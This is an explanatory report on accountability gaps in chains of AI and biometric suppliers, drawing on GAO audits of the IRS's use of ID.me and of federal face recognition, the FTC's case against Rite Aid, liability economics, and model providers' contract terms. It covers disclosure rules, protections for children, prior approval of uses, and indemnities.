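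### The IRS and ID.me

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lets people see their tax records online once they have proved who they are. Since June 2021, a private company, ID.me, has verified users' identities for the more sensitive services. Users typically upload an identity document and a selfie. People accessed these services more than 150 million times between June 2021 and November 2024.

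The IRS bought ID.me's software licenses and support through a reseller, V3Gate, by placing orders under an agreement between V3Gate and the Treasury, the IRS's parent department. V3Gate is therefore the distributor in this chain, and the IRS is the deployer. The trade publication FedScoop reports that the IRS committed $234.7 million under the agreement up to April 2025.

For GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), auditors spent 17 months reviewing contracts and performance data and interviewing officials and staff at the IRS, the Treasury, V3Gate and ID.me. They found that the IRS supervised ID.me a fair amount. It had issued 12 directives on protecting users' privacy, checked data against the terms of the contract, and met with the company every two weeks.

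The IRS lacked its own standard for judging the results. It could not show that it had measurable goals for the program or a documented procedure for regularly evaluating the vendor. ID.me sent it weekly performance reports, but officials were "unable to demonstrate how they used any performance data" to evaluate the company's work, according to GAO's report, quoted in Nextgov's *IRS isn't sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025).

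This matters because an identity check can admit an impostor or turn away an honest taxpayer, and a stricter check that reduces the first error tends to increase the second. If a weekly report shows that 15 percent of applicants failed, the system could be stopping a lot of fraud, or it could be unable to read older driver's licenses. The IRS can learn little from that figure unless it decides how many errors of each kind it will tolerate and finds a way to measure them.

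Part of the cause was the type of contract. The IRS told GAO that because it had used a contract for products, it did not have to write a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how an agency will measure a contractor's performance, and it did not write one. Nextgov reported that ID.me was the only vendor that met the required standards at the time, and that the agreement let the IRS move quickly. The agency therefore bought a continuing service much as it might buy a batch of software licenses. Companies that add a language model to an existing cloud contract could easily do the same, and end up with detailed reports on speed and cost but no agreed limit on wrong answers.

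GAO's other main finding was that the IRS had not put ID.me's technology on its list of AI systems, though ID.me acknowledges that it uses AI. Federal rules require most agencies to list the AI they use, including AI that contractors run for them, and the IRS has its own oversight process for such systems. According to MeriTalk, officials told GAO they had not known that the agency's AI requirements applied to ID.me. A buyer can overlook such a duty without meaning to, because it thinks of the purchase as an identity service and never asks whether the service uses AI.

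Biometric Update reports that ID.me's contract with the IRS requires it to delete biometric data within 48 hours and chat transcripts within 30 days, and that the IRS relied heavily on the company's word that it did so. CBP similarly trusted most of its airlines to delete data.

GAO made four recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. They include setting measurable goals, evaluating the program regularly, and bringing ID.me's AI into the agency's inventory and oversight process. The purchase agreement was due to end in August 2025, which gave the IRS a chance to write better terms.

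### Agencies that did not know what their staff used

In 2021, GAO reported that 13 federal agencies did not know which outside face recognition systems their investigators used. The IRS, by contrast, knew that it was using ID.me.

GAO sent a questionnaire to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty said they owned face recognition systems or used someone else's. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 had used systems owned by state or local agencies, companies or other non-federal bodies. Only one, which FEDweek identifies as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, knew which systems its employees were using.

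The other 13 could not look up the answer. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, said in an interview reported by ExecutiveGov that one agency had to poll its employees because it kept no records. She said another first told GAO that its staff did not use such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

Some of these chains had hardly any contract to examine. Fish and Wildlife Service investigators used a commercial system under a subscription with two licensed users, but Secret Service agents could also use a system belonging to a partner police force. In the second case, an agency may have no agreement with the system's supplier and no invoice showing that its agents use the system. It cannot ask how accurate the system is or what happens to the photos its agents upload.

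GAO made two recommendations to each of the 13 agencies, first to set up a way to track the outside systems and then to assess their risks. By March 2026, almost five years later, the 26 recommendations stood as follows.

| Status | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 17 | FBI, CBP, Secret Service, US Marshals Service |
| No longer valid, because the agency had stopped using such systems | 4 | Fish and Wildlife Service, Capitol Police |
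| Open, in whole or in part | 5 | Drug Enforcement Administration; Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives |

Tracking was fairly simple. By March 2022, the Secret Service had added fields to its case software for the system's name, its owner and the date of use. Risk assessments took longer. CBP supplied one in November 2024, and the FBI did so in June 2025.

The IRS's criminal investigators have reported no further use of outside systems since they had to seek approval for it, and the Capitol Police have recorded none since they began to track it. Perhaps the tools had never been very useful to them, and a little paperwork was enough to put people off. Some searches may also now go unrecorded, which is hard to rule out when employees report their own use.

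Four of the five open recommendations are addressed to two Justice Department agencies. An interim department policy from December 2023 requires both agencies to track their use of face recognition. The department then put its final policy on hold, and both agencies are waiting for that policy before they write their own rules.

Language models may well present the same problem on a larger scale. An employee can open a chatbot in a browser without a license, and an employer that has never approved a chatbot can easily believe its staff do not use one.

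### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other offenses. It obtained the technology from two vendors in succession. Store staff added photos to a watchlist that grew to tens of thousands of people. The system compared customers' faces on camera with the watchlist and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. Most entries included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it.

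The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023 and proposed a settlement at the same time, so its allegations were never tested at trial. The FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid took no reasonable steps to find out how often the matches were wrong, before or after installing the system. Company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they did so for only about a third.

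The FTC therefore looked for matches that were very unlikely to be correct, which Rite Aid had the data to do itself. During those months the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had added the photo. More than 2,000 alerts placed the same person in distant cities within an implausibly short time. One photo from a store in the Bronx led to over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles.

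Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false face recognition match. In another store, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photo they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

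Both vendors had protected themselves with disclaimers. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts described each match as probable and advised discretion. This left the checking to Rite Aid, which asked neither vendor for test results, even after seeing many false matches from the first vendor's software.

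Store employees also lacked useful information. The software gave each match a confidence score, but the alerts generally omitted it, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid told employees to call out the suspect's name before asking the person to leave, but by July 2020 most watchlist entries had no name.

A 2010 FTC order already required Rite Aid to choose service providers capable of protecting personal information and to bind them by contract to do so. The FTC says Rite Aid did not meet these requirements either. According to the agency's plain-language account of the case, Rite Aid vetted some vendors, including ones it considered high risk, only through conversations. It did not reassess them periodically, and its contracts contained few or no security requirements.

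The proposed settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, the company must also delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. That last term works like a flow-down clause because the regulator reaches the vendors through their customer. Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time, so the settlement also needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

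The FTC sued Rite Aid and a subsidiary, but neither vendor. It treated the company that used the system on the public as responsible for checking it, regardless of what the vendors had disclaimed. Strictly speaking, this case may not involve an accountability gap, because Rite Aid had a legal duty to avoid unfair harm, held the alert records, could switch the system off and had to answer to the FTC. In practice, though, it answered to hardly anyone for years. Rite Aid had not told customers who complained about being stopped that software was involved, and the FTC sued three years after the company had stopped using the system.

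### Which conditions failed

These cases cannot show how often contracted AI systems go wrong. A known breach led to the Perceptics review, and a House subcommittee chairman requested the one on ID.me. When every company in a chain does its job, there is usually no investigation to report it. CBP's checks after the Perceptics breach give limited evidence of more ordinary conditions. At the three sites its staff examined most closely, they found no traveler images on the devices.

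GAO's survey comes closest to providing a rate, finding that 13 of 14 agencies could not name the systems their staff used. But Reason's *Federal Law Enforcement Is Running Roughshod Over Facial Recognition Privacy, Says GAO* notes that GAO surveyed only 42 of the 86 federal agencies that employ full-time law enforcement officers. The 13-of-14 figure also measures poor record-keeping, not harm.

The table below does not list inability to act, perhaps partly because investigators direct recommendations and lawsuits at organizations that can change something. CBP could close a USB port, and Rite Aid could turn off its cameras. A deployer that rents a language model often cannot repair a fault in the model itself, so inability to act may matter much more in those chains.

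| Case | Duty | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptics | Keep travelers' images off the company's own network | Answerability, because nobody checked Perceptics before the breach; CBP also lacked sight of the copying |
| TSA vendor | Protect images of identity documents | Sight, because the TSA did not know that the vendor could extract them |
| IRS and ID.me | Judge whether the identity checks work well enough | Obligation, because the type of contract required no plan for measuring performance; answerability, because ID.me had no IRS targets to meet |
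| Outside face recognition | Assess the risks of the systems that staff use | Sight, because 13 of 14 agencies did not know which systems those were |
| Rite Aid | Make sure matches are reliable before acting on them | Answerability in practice, until the FTC sued; the vendors had also disclaimed any obligation |

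## Why divided responsibility weakens the incentive to take care

Several of the companies in these cases could have prevented the problems cheaply but had little to gain from doing so. Economists have studied this situation for decades, mostly in accidents, partnerships and government contracting, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI supply chains.

### A shared loss

Suppose a model provider could add a safeguard that makes its model less likely to present guesses as facts. The safeguard costs 30 and reduces expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) by 50. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls such a precaution cost-justified because it costs less than the harm it should prevent. But if the provider bears only 40 percent of any loss and the bicycle shop bears the rest, the provider would spend 30 to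 save itself 20, so it would not add the safeguard.

A party that considers only its own costs takes a precaution when:

share of the loss × harm avoided > cost of the precaution

A safeguard is worthwhile for everyone together whenever it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose one would prevent a loss of 50, of which the provider would bear 20. The provider would skip it at any cost between 20 and 50, even though it would be worthwhile overall. If the safeguard cost 30, the provider would have to bear more than 60 percent of the loss to gain from buying it.

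The safeguard would save the shop 30, so if the shop paid the provider 15 toward it, both would be better off. But such deals are hard to reach along a supply chain. The shop may have no contract with the provider, may never have heard of the safeguard, and could not easily tell whether it worked. If thousands of shops would benefit, each would prefer the others to pay.

Sometimes no deal is possible, because much of the loss falls on someone who has no contract with anyone in the chain. Suppose the provider bears 40 percent of the loss, the shop bears 10 percent, and a courier whom the chatbot wrongly accuses of theft bears 50 percent. The safeguard now saves the shop only 5, which is less than the 10 the provider would need. The courier would gain 25, but he has no part in the negotiation.

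*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. An employee who approves an agent's final step may take the blame for an error caused by the agent's memory component. The employee therefore has good reason to be careful but may be unable to see the fault. The component's designer could fix it but has no incentive to, because they have nothing at stake.

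### Why no split of the loss works for everyone

Moving more of the loss to the provider would fix this example, but only by weakening the shop's incentives. Suppose the shop can also buy a safeguard, such as having an employee review the chatbot's answers, which also costs 30 and prevents 50 of harm. Each company will buy its safeguard only if it bears more than 60 percent of the loss, and they cannot both bear that much.

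*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves a general version of this. It considers teams whose members share what they produce, but the same reasoning applies to a shared loss. Each member stops adding effort when another dollar's worth would bring that member less than a dollar. A company that bears half the loss therefore stops spending on care once another dollar would prevent less than two dollars of harm. To spend the amount that is best for everyone, it would have to bear the whole of any additional loss, and so would every other member. If the shares add up to one, at most one party can bear the whole loss.

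Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, present the short version of this argument under the heading "Fake Proof". The algebra covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with the result, but a team could choose one with a sudden jump, such as a large penalty below some target. The full theorem rules those out too, as long as the members' shares add up to exactly the total being divided.

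The remedy is to make the provider and the shop each pay the whole loss. Each would then spend 30 to save 50, so both would take care. The drawback is that an accident causing 1,000 of harm would cost the two companies 2,000 in total. Someone outside the team has to collect the surplus, which Holmstrom sees as a reason to have an owner or other principal separate from the people doing the work. In an AI supply chain, this could be a regulator that collects fines.

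Charging everyone in full has other drawbacks. A small software firm might leave the market rather than risk paying in full for accidents that happen despite good precautions. The companies would also share an interest in hiding accidents, since settling privately with the victim would halve their total payment.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when team members dislike risk. He suggested a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the result is poor. Courts seem very unlikely to treat software suppliers this way.

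The theorem matters most where people can see the result but not who contributed what. If the shop could check whether the provider had installed the safeguard, it could pay for the installation, and how they split later losses would matter much less.

### Quality that a contract does not cover

Even a buyer with a direct contract may struggle to pay a contractor to take care, because it cannot describe everything it wants in advance. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies this problem to work out when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees. In the paper's model, a contractor can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or into improving quality. Neither change breaches the contract, which is too vague to rule it out.

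A contractor that controls its own operation can cut costs without asking anyone and keep all the savings. Suppose the shop's software firm spends 20 on moving the chatbot to a cheaper model, which saves the firm 40 in fees but gives worse answers that cost the shop and its customers 30. The firm gains 20, but the firm, the shop and its customers together lose 10. Once the firm has made the switch, the shop cannot profitably pay it to switch back, because the firm would want at least 40 to give up its savings, while the shop and its customers would gain only 30.

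The firm has too little incentive to improve the chatbot, because it earns nothing extra unless the shop agrees to a higher price. In the paper's model, the two sides split the gain equally. An improvement worth 20 that takes 15 of effort would earn the firm only 10, so the firm doesn't make it. A government employee has even less incentive to make improvements, which is why contracting out can raise quality as well as lower costs.

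The paper applies the model to private prisons, which were perhaps 10 percent cheaper than public ones. An American accreditation body had 463 standards for prisons. Its food standards covered the number of meals, their calories and the time between them, but its standard on force was vague. It allowed force for purposes such as self-defense and preventing escapes, and "only as a last resort". The staff standards said little about the quality of guards, who accounted for much of the cost.

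When Tennessee compared three prisons, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in 15 months, while the two public ones reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three highly and gave the gap little weight because the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At an immigration detention center in New Jersey, a contractor hired guards who had previously watched over warehouse goods. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, and these hires did not breach it, but the contractor did break its promises on training. A riot broke out at the center in 1995.

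Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. They also say the problem largely disappears if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among competing suppliers, because a supplier that cuts quality then has to accept a lower price. A bicycle shop would soon notice if its chatbot was slow or rude, but it would probably miss dangerous battery advice given in one conversation out of a thousand. Competition therefore protects the shop better against slow or rude service than against rare but dangerous advice.

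### Companies too poor to pay

Making the software firm legally liable for all the harm it caused would still have little effect if the firm had no money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Such a person treats the $100,000 liability exactly like one of $30,000, because that is the most anyone can collect.

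Suppose a firm can run a $1,000 test that would lower the probability of a $100,000 accident from 4 percent to 2 percent. The test would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, so the firm should run it. But if the firm can lose at most $30,000, the test reduces its expected liability by only $600, so it skips the test. Shavell shows that under strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes even if it was careful, the parties with the fewest assets take no care, and above that level, care rises with assets.

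A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it was careless, gives a stronger incentive. If the firm runs the test, it escapes liability altogether, which saves it 4 percent of $30,000, or $1,200, more than the test costs. But a firm with $20,000 would save only $800 and would skip the test under either rule. A court must also be able to tell what proper care was, which may be hard with a new technology.

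Insurance could help, but poor firms have little reason to buy it. If the firm with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A law can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can also keep out small firms whose work would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if the insurer can observe how careful a firm is and adjust the premium to match. Otherwise, it tends to weaken care. An insurer could fairly easily confirm that a software firm keeps logs, but judging how thoroughly anyone reads them would be harder.

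A rich company may also escape liability because nobody sues it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from inability to pay. If only one victim in five learns that a chatbot caused the harm, even a rich company's expected liability is a fifth of what it would be if every victim knew. A courier who loses his job over a chatbot's note may never find out that software wrote it, and rules requiring companies to hold minimum assets would not help him.

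### When a weak rule lowers safety

The examples so far treat each company's choice separately. In practice, an integrator decides how much to spend on safety after seeing the provider's model, and the provider can anticipate that decision. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes this as a three-step game in which the provider and the integrator agree how to split the revenue, the provider builds a general model, and the integrator then adapts it for a particular use. Depending on its costs and likely revenue, an integrator may improve the model, sell it unchanged, or decline the deal.

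Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator to a game-theoretic model.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, for the integrator's finished product, or for both.
2. The two companies agree on a split of the revenue.
3. The provider chooses how safe to make its model, or abandons the project.
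4. The integrator chooses how much safety to add, or abandons the project.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises in step with the product's final safety.

Each company pays for its own work, and the cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so the second improvement costs more than the first. If one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue and the companies split it equally, the paper's formulas give these results:

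| Minimum safety required | Added by provider | Added by integrator | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the integrator's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider's model and 1 for the integrator's product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the integrator adds 0.25 to the product's safety, however much the provider has contributed. If the provider does less, the finished product is less safe and earns less, so the provider has a reason to contribute. Requiring the finished product to meet a minimum safety level of 0.49 removes that reason. If the provider contributes nothing, the integrator must reach 0.49 alone, and it will, because it still makes a tiny profit. The provider then loses a little revenue but saves the entire cost of contributing.

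The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. With a minimum of 0.40, the provider again contributes nothing and final safety falls to 0.40. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than having no rule. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by ignoring the rule, and at 0.50 or above, the product is at least as safe as it was without one.

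Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak minimum requirement backfires. The larger the provider's share, the wider the range of harmful rules. In their worked example, the companies choose a new split once they know about the 0.49 rule. The integrator's share falls to about 12 percent and its profit falls to zero, and the provider does just enough to keep the integrator from leaving.

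The last row of the table shows why companies might welcome a stricter rule. Both earn more at a safety level of 1 than at 0.50, so they would gladly promise each other to aim for 1. But the integrator moves last, and once the provider has done its part, the integrator earns more by adding only 0.25. Holmstrom's problem arises again because each company bears the full cost of its work but receives half the benefit. A rule that sets minimum levels for both companies makes the promise credible.

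These results depend on the assumption that customers pay more for a safer product. The courier does not appear in the game, and a regulator that wanted to protect him might require more safety than either company would like. The regulator in the game also enforces its rules perfectly. The paper's simulations add a second attribute, performance, and show the same kind of backfiring, but they too use invented costs rather than data from companies.

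A newer paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In its model, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to answer questions about cancellations. The provider invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training before competing for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer AI model.

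Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for the firms' products does not backfire. It either changes nothing or raises safety, although a very strict one may lead firms to give up the model. He attributes the difference from the earlier paper partly to that paper's cost formula and partly to its lack of competition between firms. Given this disagreement, backfiring seems worth checking for when writing a rule, but it seems a poor reason to avoid rules for integrators altogether.

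In both models, the provider may do too little safety work. In Tsoy's model, this work benefits every customer, so the provider's incentive grows with the number of customers, and in a large enough market it may do all the work itself. But it negotiates with each firm separately and captures only part of the value it creates. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, yet no single negotiation produces that payment. The provider also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, a common way to sell API access.

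In Tsoy's model, competition instead leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. That may still be too little, since an industry can maximize its profit while leaving outsiders to bear a good deal of harm. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

### How far reputation closes the gap

Companies do not usually calculate this coldly, and they have more to lose than a share of the damages. A provider that becomes known for unreliable models loses customers. A software firm wants the shop to renew its contract, and any company may fear a lawsuit whose cost it cannot predict. If these pressures are strong enough, how the loss is split has little effect on how much care companies take.

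The opening example suggests how strong they need to be. Installing the safeguard would have cost the provider only 10 more than it expected to save. If losing its customers would cost it 200, a 5 percent chance that they would discover the omission and leave would make up the difference. A well-known provider may face at least a 5 percent chance, since news reports about a chatbot's mistake often name the model behind it.

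The airlines in the US exit program offer a partial test. Industry representatives told Gambler's team at GAO that they feared liability. That fear gave airlines a reason to delete travelers' photos but no reason to photograph every traveler, and HSToday reported that gate agents in a hurry skipped some passengers.

Perceptics already supplied CBP when it copied the border photos, and that ongoing relationship did not stop it. Many other suppliers probably do take care because they want the next contract.

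Reputational damage also tends to fall on the company whose name the customer knows. Tsoy's analysis counts this damage among the losses that accidents impose on firms using the AI model. The model's provider can still underinvest, because those losses affect it only through the fees it can negotiate. If customers abandon the bicycle shop over its chatbot, the shop will probably complain to the software firm or replace it with another, which may well use the same AI model.

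## What contracts require and what they leave out

Contracts can require some of the care that incentives do not produce. A bicycle shop worried about dangerous battery advice can pay its software firm to check for it and make that a duty in their contract. But that contract covers only the shop and the software firm. The firm rents its model on the model provider's standard terms, which it usually accepts by clicking a button, and those terms put most of the duties on the firm.

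### Who answers for the end user

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a company to build the Claude models into products for its own customers. The version dated June 17, 2025 was still current on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The company is responsible for everything that happens under its account and must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first.

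The other large providers have similar rules. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI made customers responsible for what end users did through their applications, and "solely responsible" for all use of the output. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make developers responsible for their own use of generated content and for its use by anyone they share it with.

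In the bicycle shop's chain, the software firm is responsible for all of this. The shop decides which questions the chatbot handles and what happens to the answers, but Anthropic's terms have no separate category for it. They call both the firm's business customers and the people who type the questions "Users", so a rule for "Users" doesn't specify whether the shop or the shopper must comply.

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* gives a sensible reason for this arrangement: developers control their product's design, its audience and the content that flows through it, so they are best placed to deal with its particular risks. A model provider can hardly know that one chatbot among thousands gives advice on batteries. The argument is weaker for faults in the model itself, which the software firm can work around but cannot repair.

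### Passing rules down the chain

CBP required airlines to put a flow-down clause in their contracts with suppliers. Model providers require such clauses less often. Google comes fairly close in its general API terms by telling developers to "require" their end users to comply with the law and the terms. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers promised not to permit end users to break OpenAI's policies, but could decide how to prevent it.

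OpenAI does use a full flow-down clause for one product, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to clearly disclose that the speech comes from AI, forbid them from deliberately removing the markers OpenAI uses to identify the speech's origin, and require them to hold end users to the same rules. OpenAI also excludes the tool from its promise to cover copyright claims against customers. It seems to impose the strictest duties on the products it expects to cause the most trouble.

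The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It applies to API customers, to companies that get Claude through cloud platforms or authorized resellers, and to the end users of products built on Claude. But a bicycle shop that uses a software firm's Claude-based product and has never accepted an agreement with Anthropic has not promised Anthropic anything. Anthropic can enforce the policy against the shop mainly through the software firm, which stands to lose its account.

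The firm's own duty has become stricter. Under older terms for customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which the security company Contrast Security hosts on its website, Anthropic asked customers for "reasonable efforts" to make end users comply. The current commercial terms allow the customer and its users to use the service only in compliance with the policy, so the software firm now falls short if the shop breaks a rule, however hard the firm tried to prevent it. The terms do not require the firm to write the policy into its contract with the shop, though that would be the obvious way to prevent a violation.

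### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The notice does not have to name Claude. This disclosure is one of the simplest duties in any of the contracts, since a single line of text can satisfy it.

Suppose the software firm rents Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the firm must follow both Anthropic's rules and the cloud platform's policies, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the platform. The disclosure rule still applies in full to the firm, because it has an agreement with Anthropic even though it buys from Amazon.

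The firm can build the notice into the chat window so that the shop cannot remove it. This would be the safest design, and it would work even if nobody at the shop had heard of the rule. But if the firm lets the shop design the window, the shop might name the chatbot "Anna", add a photo of a smiling woman and delete the notice to save space. These changes would put the firm in breach, and it would have no clear ground for objecting unless its contract with the shop included the rule.

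This rule doesn't help the courier whom the chatbot accuses of theft, because he never talks to the chatbot. A different part of the policy might help him. Anthropic lists areas in which AI recommendations can seriously affect a person, including the evaluation and discipline of workers. In these areas, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told about the AI.

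If the delivery company fires the courier because of the chatbot's note, however, it is unclear who would have to tell him. The delivery company made the decision, but it does not use Claude and may not know that software wrote the note. The shop uses Claude, but it probably sees the note as an ordinary parcel complaint and never learns that the courier lost his job. The duty therefore does not reach the courier, whom it was meant to protect.

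An earlier version of Anthropic's policy would have left the courier worse off. It limited these safeguards to output that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so a note from a shop to a delivery company would have been exempt. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

Intermediaries may also pass on outdated rules. Thomson Reuters, which sells software and information to lawyers and other professionals, hosts a copy of Anthropic's usage policy whose wording matches a version Anthropic has since archived. Under that version, businesses that used AI to help inform their decisions had to tell "your customers" so. The courier is not the shop's customer, so a shop that followed the old text would not have to tell him.

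Databricks, a data platform, similarly hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which OpenAI replaced in November 2026. A contract can avoid outdated copies by referring to the provider's latest terms, as a sample clause published by Law Insider does for Anthropic. But the customer then agrees in advance to rules it has not seen. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and a software firm that has one-year contracts with its shops may be unable to change them that quickly.

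The duty to disclose also depends on which model the firm rents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit deceit and impersonation but contain no general duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. A chatbot that claimed to be human would presumably break these rules, but one that never mentioned being AI might not. According to ConductAtlas, Google forbids deceiving people by presenting AI content as solely human-made, which might also allow a chatbot to say nothing about being AI. If the software firm moved the shop's chatbot from Claude to a cheaper model, the contractual duty to disclose could disappear without the shop noticing. A law might still require disclosure, and OpenAI reminds customers that its rules do not replace legal requirements.

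### Products that children use

The providers disagree about whether children should use products built on their models at all. Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in any service that is aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. Taken literally, this could rule out a chatbot for a children's bicycle shop, even if the shop expects only parents to write to it. However, Google states that these terms do not govern direct use of its cloud platform, so a firm that gets its AI services there has to check different terms.

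OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed minors to use its services with a parent's or guardian's consent. The company's current usage policies forbid exposing minors to graphic violence, encouraging unhealthy diets or promoting dangerous challenges to them. These rules specify results but leave the customer to work out how to recognize a child.

Anthropic limits its own consumer services to adults but lets other companies offer Claude to children. Its usage policy requires those companies to follow separate guidelines, which say that organizations "should" adopt extra safeguards, such as age checks, content filters and ways of reporting problems, and "must" tell users that they are dealing with AI. The child safety guidance, however, describes the guidelines as safeguards that Anthropic requires.

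The enforcement section of the guidelines suggests that whether safeguards such as age checks are compulsory depends on a company's record of violations. If a company has many violations and has not adopted the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to do so, and a company that refuses may lose its account. For a company with few detected violations, the safeguards are closer to advice. This is a practical way to treat thousands of small developers, but it relies on Anthropic noticing violations in products whose users it may be unable to identify as children.

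Anthropic also promises to audit organizations periodically for compliance with these safeguards. It does not specify how often or what an auditor would examine, much as CBP's audit clause lacked audit standards. The trust and safety section of the commercial terms requires other customers only to answer reasonable requests for information, including about who they are and how they use the service. These requests can reveal carelessness, but a company can lie in its answers.

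### When a provider approves a use in advance

OpenAI used to know more about its customers' products before they went on sale. The change log in its usage policies shows that in early 2022 it had a procedure called "App Review", in which developers submitted their applications and waited for approval. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait if they complied with its policies. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

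Registration gave OpenAI a description of what each product was for, although reviewing every application would be slow and a developer could change the product right after approval. Monitoring starts from the traffic, where a question about charging a battery looks much the same whether it comes from a hobbyist or from a shop's customer who will act on the answer.

In November 2026, OpenAI reinstated its prior approval requirement for distributors, which covers any service that lets third parties directly access its models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply, including any permissions they contain. An application does not need approval just because its features use an OpenAI model. In the bicycle shop's chain, the cloud platform would therefore need approval, but the software firm would not.

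The line between an application and direct access to a model could be hard to draw. A chatbot that answers only questions about bicycles is clearly an application, while a website that lets visitors choose a model from a list and type whatever they like gives them direct access. Many products probably fall in between, such as a writing assistant that will also answer almost any question.

Anthropic has long barred customers from reselling its service without its express approval. Its usage policy also forbids passing off one product as another to gain access, or routing other people's requests through a consumer subscription. Google reserves the right to review applications that use looser safety settings, so approval depends on the product's risk rather than the company's place in the chain. That seems a better way to find dangerous integrators, though it misses products that are risky even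 with every filter on, such as the chatbot, whose battery advice would not trigger a filter designed for hate speech.

### Who pays for claims

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when someone else makes a claim against that party. In both OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's current terms, each side indemnifies the other, but for different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's 2025 agreement |
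|---|---|---|
| A photographer sues the software firm because its chatbot's output infringes her copyright | Anthropic pays, with exceptions | OpenAI pays, with exceptions |
| Someone sues the provider because the firm or its users broke the provider's usage rules | The firm pays | The firm pays |
| Someone sues the provider over the firm's product, although nobody broke a rule | The firm pays if the claim relates to data that it or its users supplied | The firm pays |
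| The courier sues the software firm over a false accusation | No indemnity from Anthropic | No indemnity from OpenAI |

The providers protect customers against intellectual property claims, which large corporate buyers worry about. For false accusations, bad safety advice and most other harms to people, it is mainly the customer who must protect the provider. OpenAI's terms are broader because they required a customer to cover claims related to its application whether or not the customer had broken a rule.

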